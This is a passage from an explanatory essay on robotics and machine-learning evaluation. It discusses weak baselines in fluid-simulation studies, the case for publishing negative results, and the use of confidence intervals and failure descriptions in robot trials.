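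Combining the crash rate with the share of completed trips would give only one operating point. Figures from several years are not a threshold sweep, because the software, roads and drivers change between years. Testing permissive settings on public roads would endanger people, so most of the curve has to come from simulation or closed tracks, and the road data can serve as a check on the setting in use.

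### Weak baselines in fluid simulation

A review from a nearby field shows how often researchers compare their methods with weak baselines. Engineers simulate air and water by solving partial differential equations, which describe how quantities such as speed and pressure change across space and time. Standard programs can trade accuracy for speed when solving these equations, and machine-learning researchers try to build even faster ones.

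In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) looked for every article that compared the speed of a machine-learning program with that of a standard one on equations related to fluids. They found 82, of which 76 claimed that machine learning was faster. They judged that 60 of the 76 (79%) had used a weak baseline, while the baselines in two others were doubtful and those in the remaining 14 seemed fair.

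They looked for two mistakes. The first was comparing a low-accuracy machine-learning program with a standard program running at much higher accuracy. This is misleading because a standard program can also run many times faster at lower accuracy. The second was choosing a standard method far slower than the best one available. Three articles reported a comparison with a weaker baseline in the abstract and one with a stronger baseline later in the text.

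McGreivy and Hakim then reran ten of the comparisons, mostly from highly cited articles, with stronger baselines. The standard program won seven. The 79% depends on their judgement of what a good baseline is, although they gave articles the benefit of the doubt when unsure. It covers one field and does not measure how common weak baselines are in robotics.

However, the first mistake has an exact counterpart in threshold sweeps. The maker of delivery robot A could compare A's middle setting with B's strict one and report that A completes 35% more deliveries (76.2% against 56.6%), even though A would also have three times as many unsafe trips. McGreivy and Hakim recommend comparing programs at equal accuracy or equal speed. For robots, this means comparing completion rates at the same unsafe-event rate, or unsafe-event rates at the same completion rate.

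The review also suggests that many failures stay unpublished. Only four of the 82 articles reported that machine learning did worse, and two reported mixed or similar results, yet machine learning did worse in most of the comparisons that McGreivy and Hakim reran.

### When a negative result is informative

Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning*, argue that journals and conferences should publish more negative results, meaning both new methods that fail to beat existing ones and existing methods that do worse than expected. When failures go unpublished, other teams spend money and computing time on the same idea. Published failures can also lead to better methods. For example, a 1994 explanation of why some neural networks had trouble learning from long sequences led to a 1997 design that dealt with the problem. Karl and colleagues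 disclose that some of their own papers had been rejected by reviewers for uncompetitive results.

The main objection is that a failed trial may show only that the researchers tuned the method badly, chose an unsuitable problem or made a programming mistake. Karl and colleagues reply that positive results can also come from lucky settings or selected datasets, so reviewers should judge the quality of the experiment in both cases.

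That reply is only partly convincing. Most programming mistakes make a robot worse, so a failure may have nothing to do with the idea being tested, while a robot that completes a hard task at least shows that the task is possible. But the objection also weakens many positive results. When a paper reports that a new policy beat a baseline, the baseline may have done worse because of poor tuning or a mistake. Reviewers who distrust failed trials for this reason should be just as suspicious of weak baselines.

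A competent baseline helps rule out the simplest explanations for a new policy's failure. If an established policy reaches its usual score on the same robot, a broken gripper or a badly placed camera is unlikely to be the cause. The new policy also needs a fair amount of tuning. Running it on a task it should easily complete can expose a programming mistake, and publishing the code lets others look for remaining mistakes.

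The test also needs enough trials to rule out an improvement or a loss that would matter. In the energy-bar test, the second policy led by five percentage points, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −24 to +34 points, so the result doesn't show that the policies are equally good. A sequential test can reach a clear answer with fewer trials, but it can't make an inconclusive result from a small test conclusive.

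*When Does Legacy Data Start to Help?* (2026) counts a drop in success as evidence of harm only if it is statistically significant, and treats other drops as noise. This avoids reading too much into small differences, but it can also hide real losses. With 20 trials per policy, a fall from 14 successes (70%) to 8 (40%) would not be significant under the paper's test (p ≈ 0.11). The report should therefore include a confidence interval for the difference, to show how large a loss is consistent with the data.

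Finally, researchers need to describe how the system failed. Toyota's two losses in simulation had similar numbers of trials, but the cup result is more useful because the team reported that the robot often did not move at all. Another team can check for the same problem or try to fix it. From the plate result, they can learn only that the adapted model did worse on that task.
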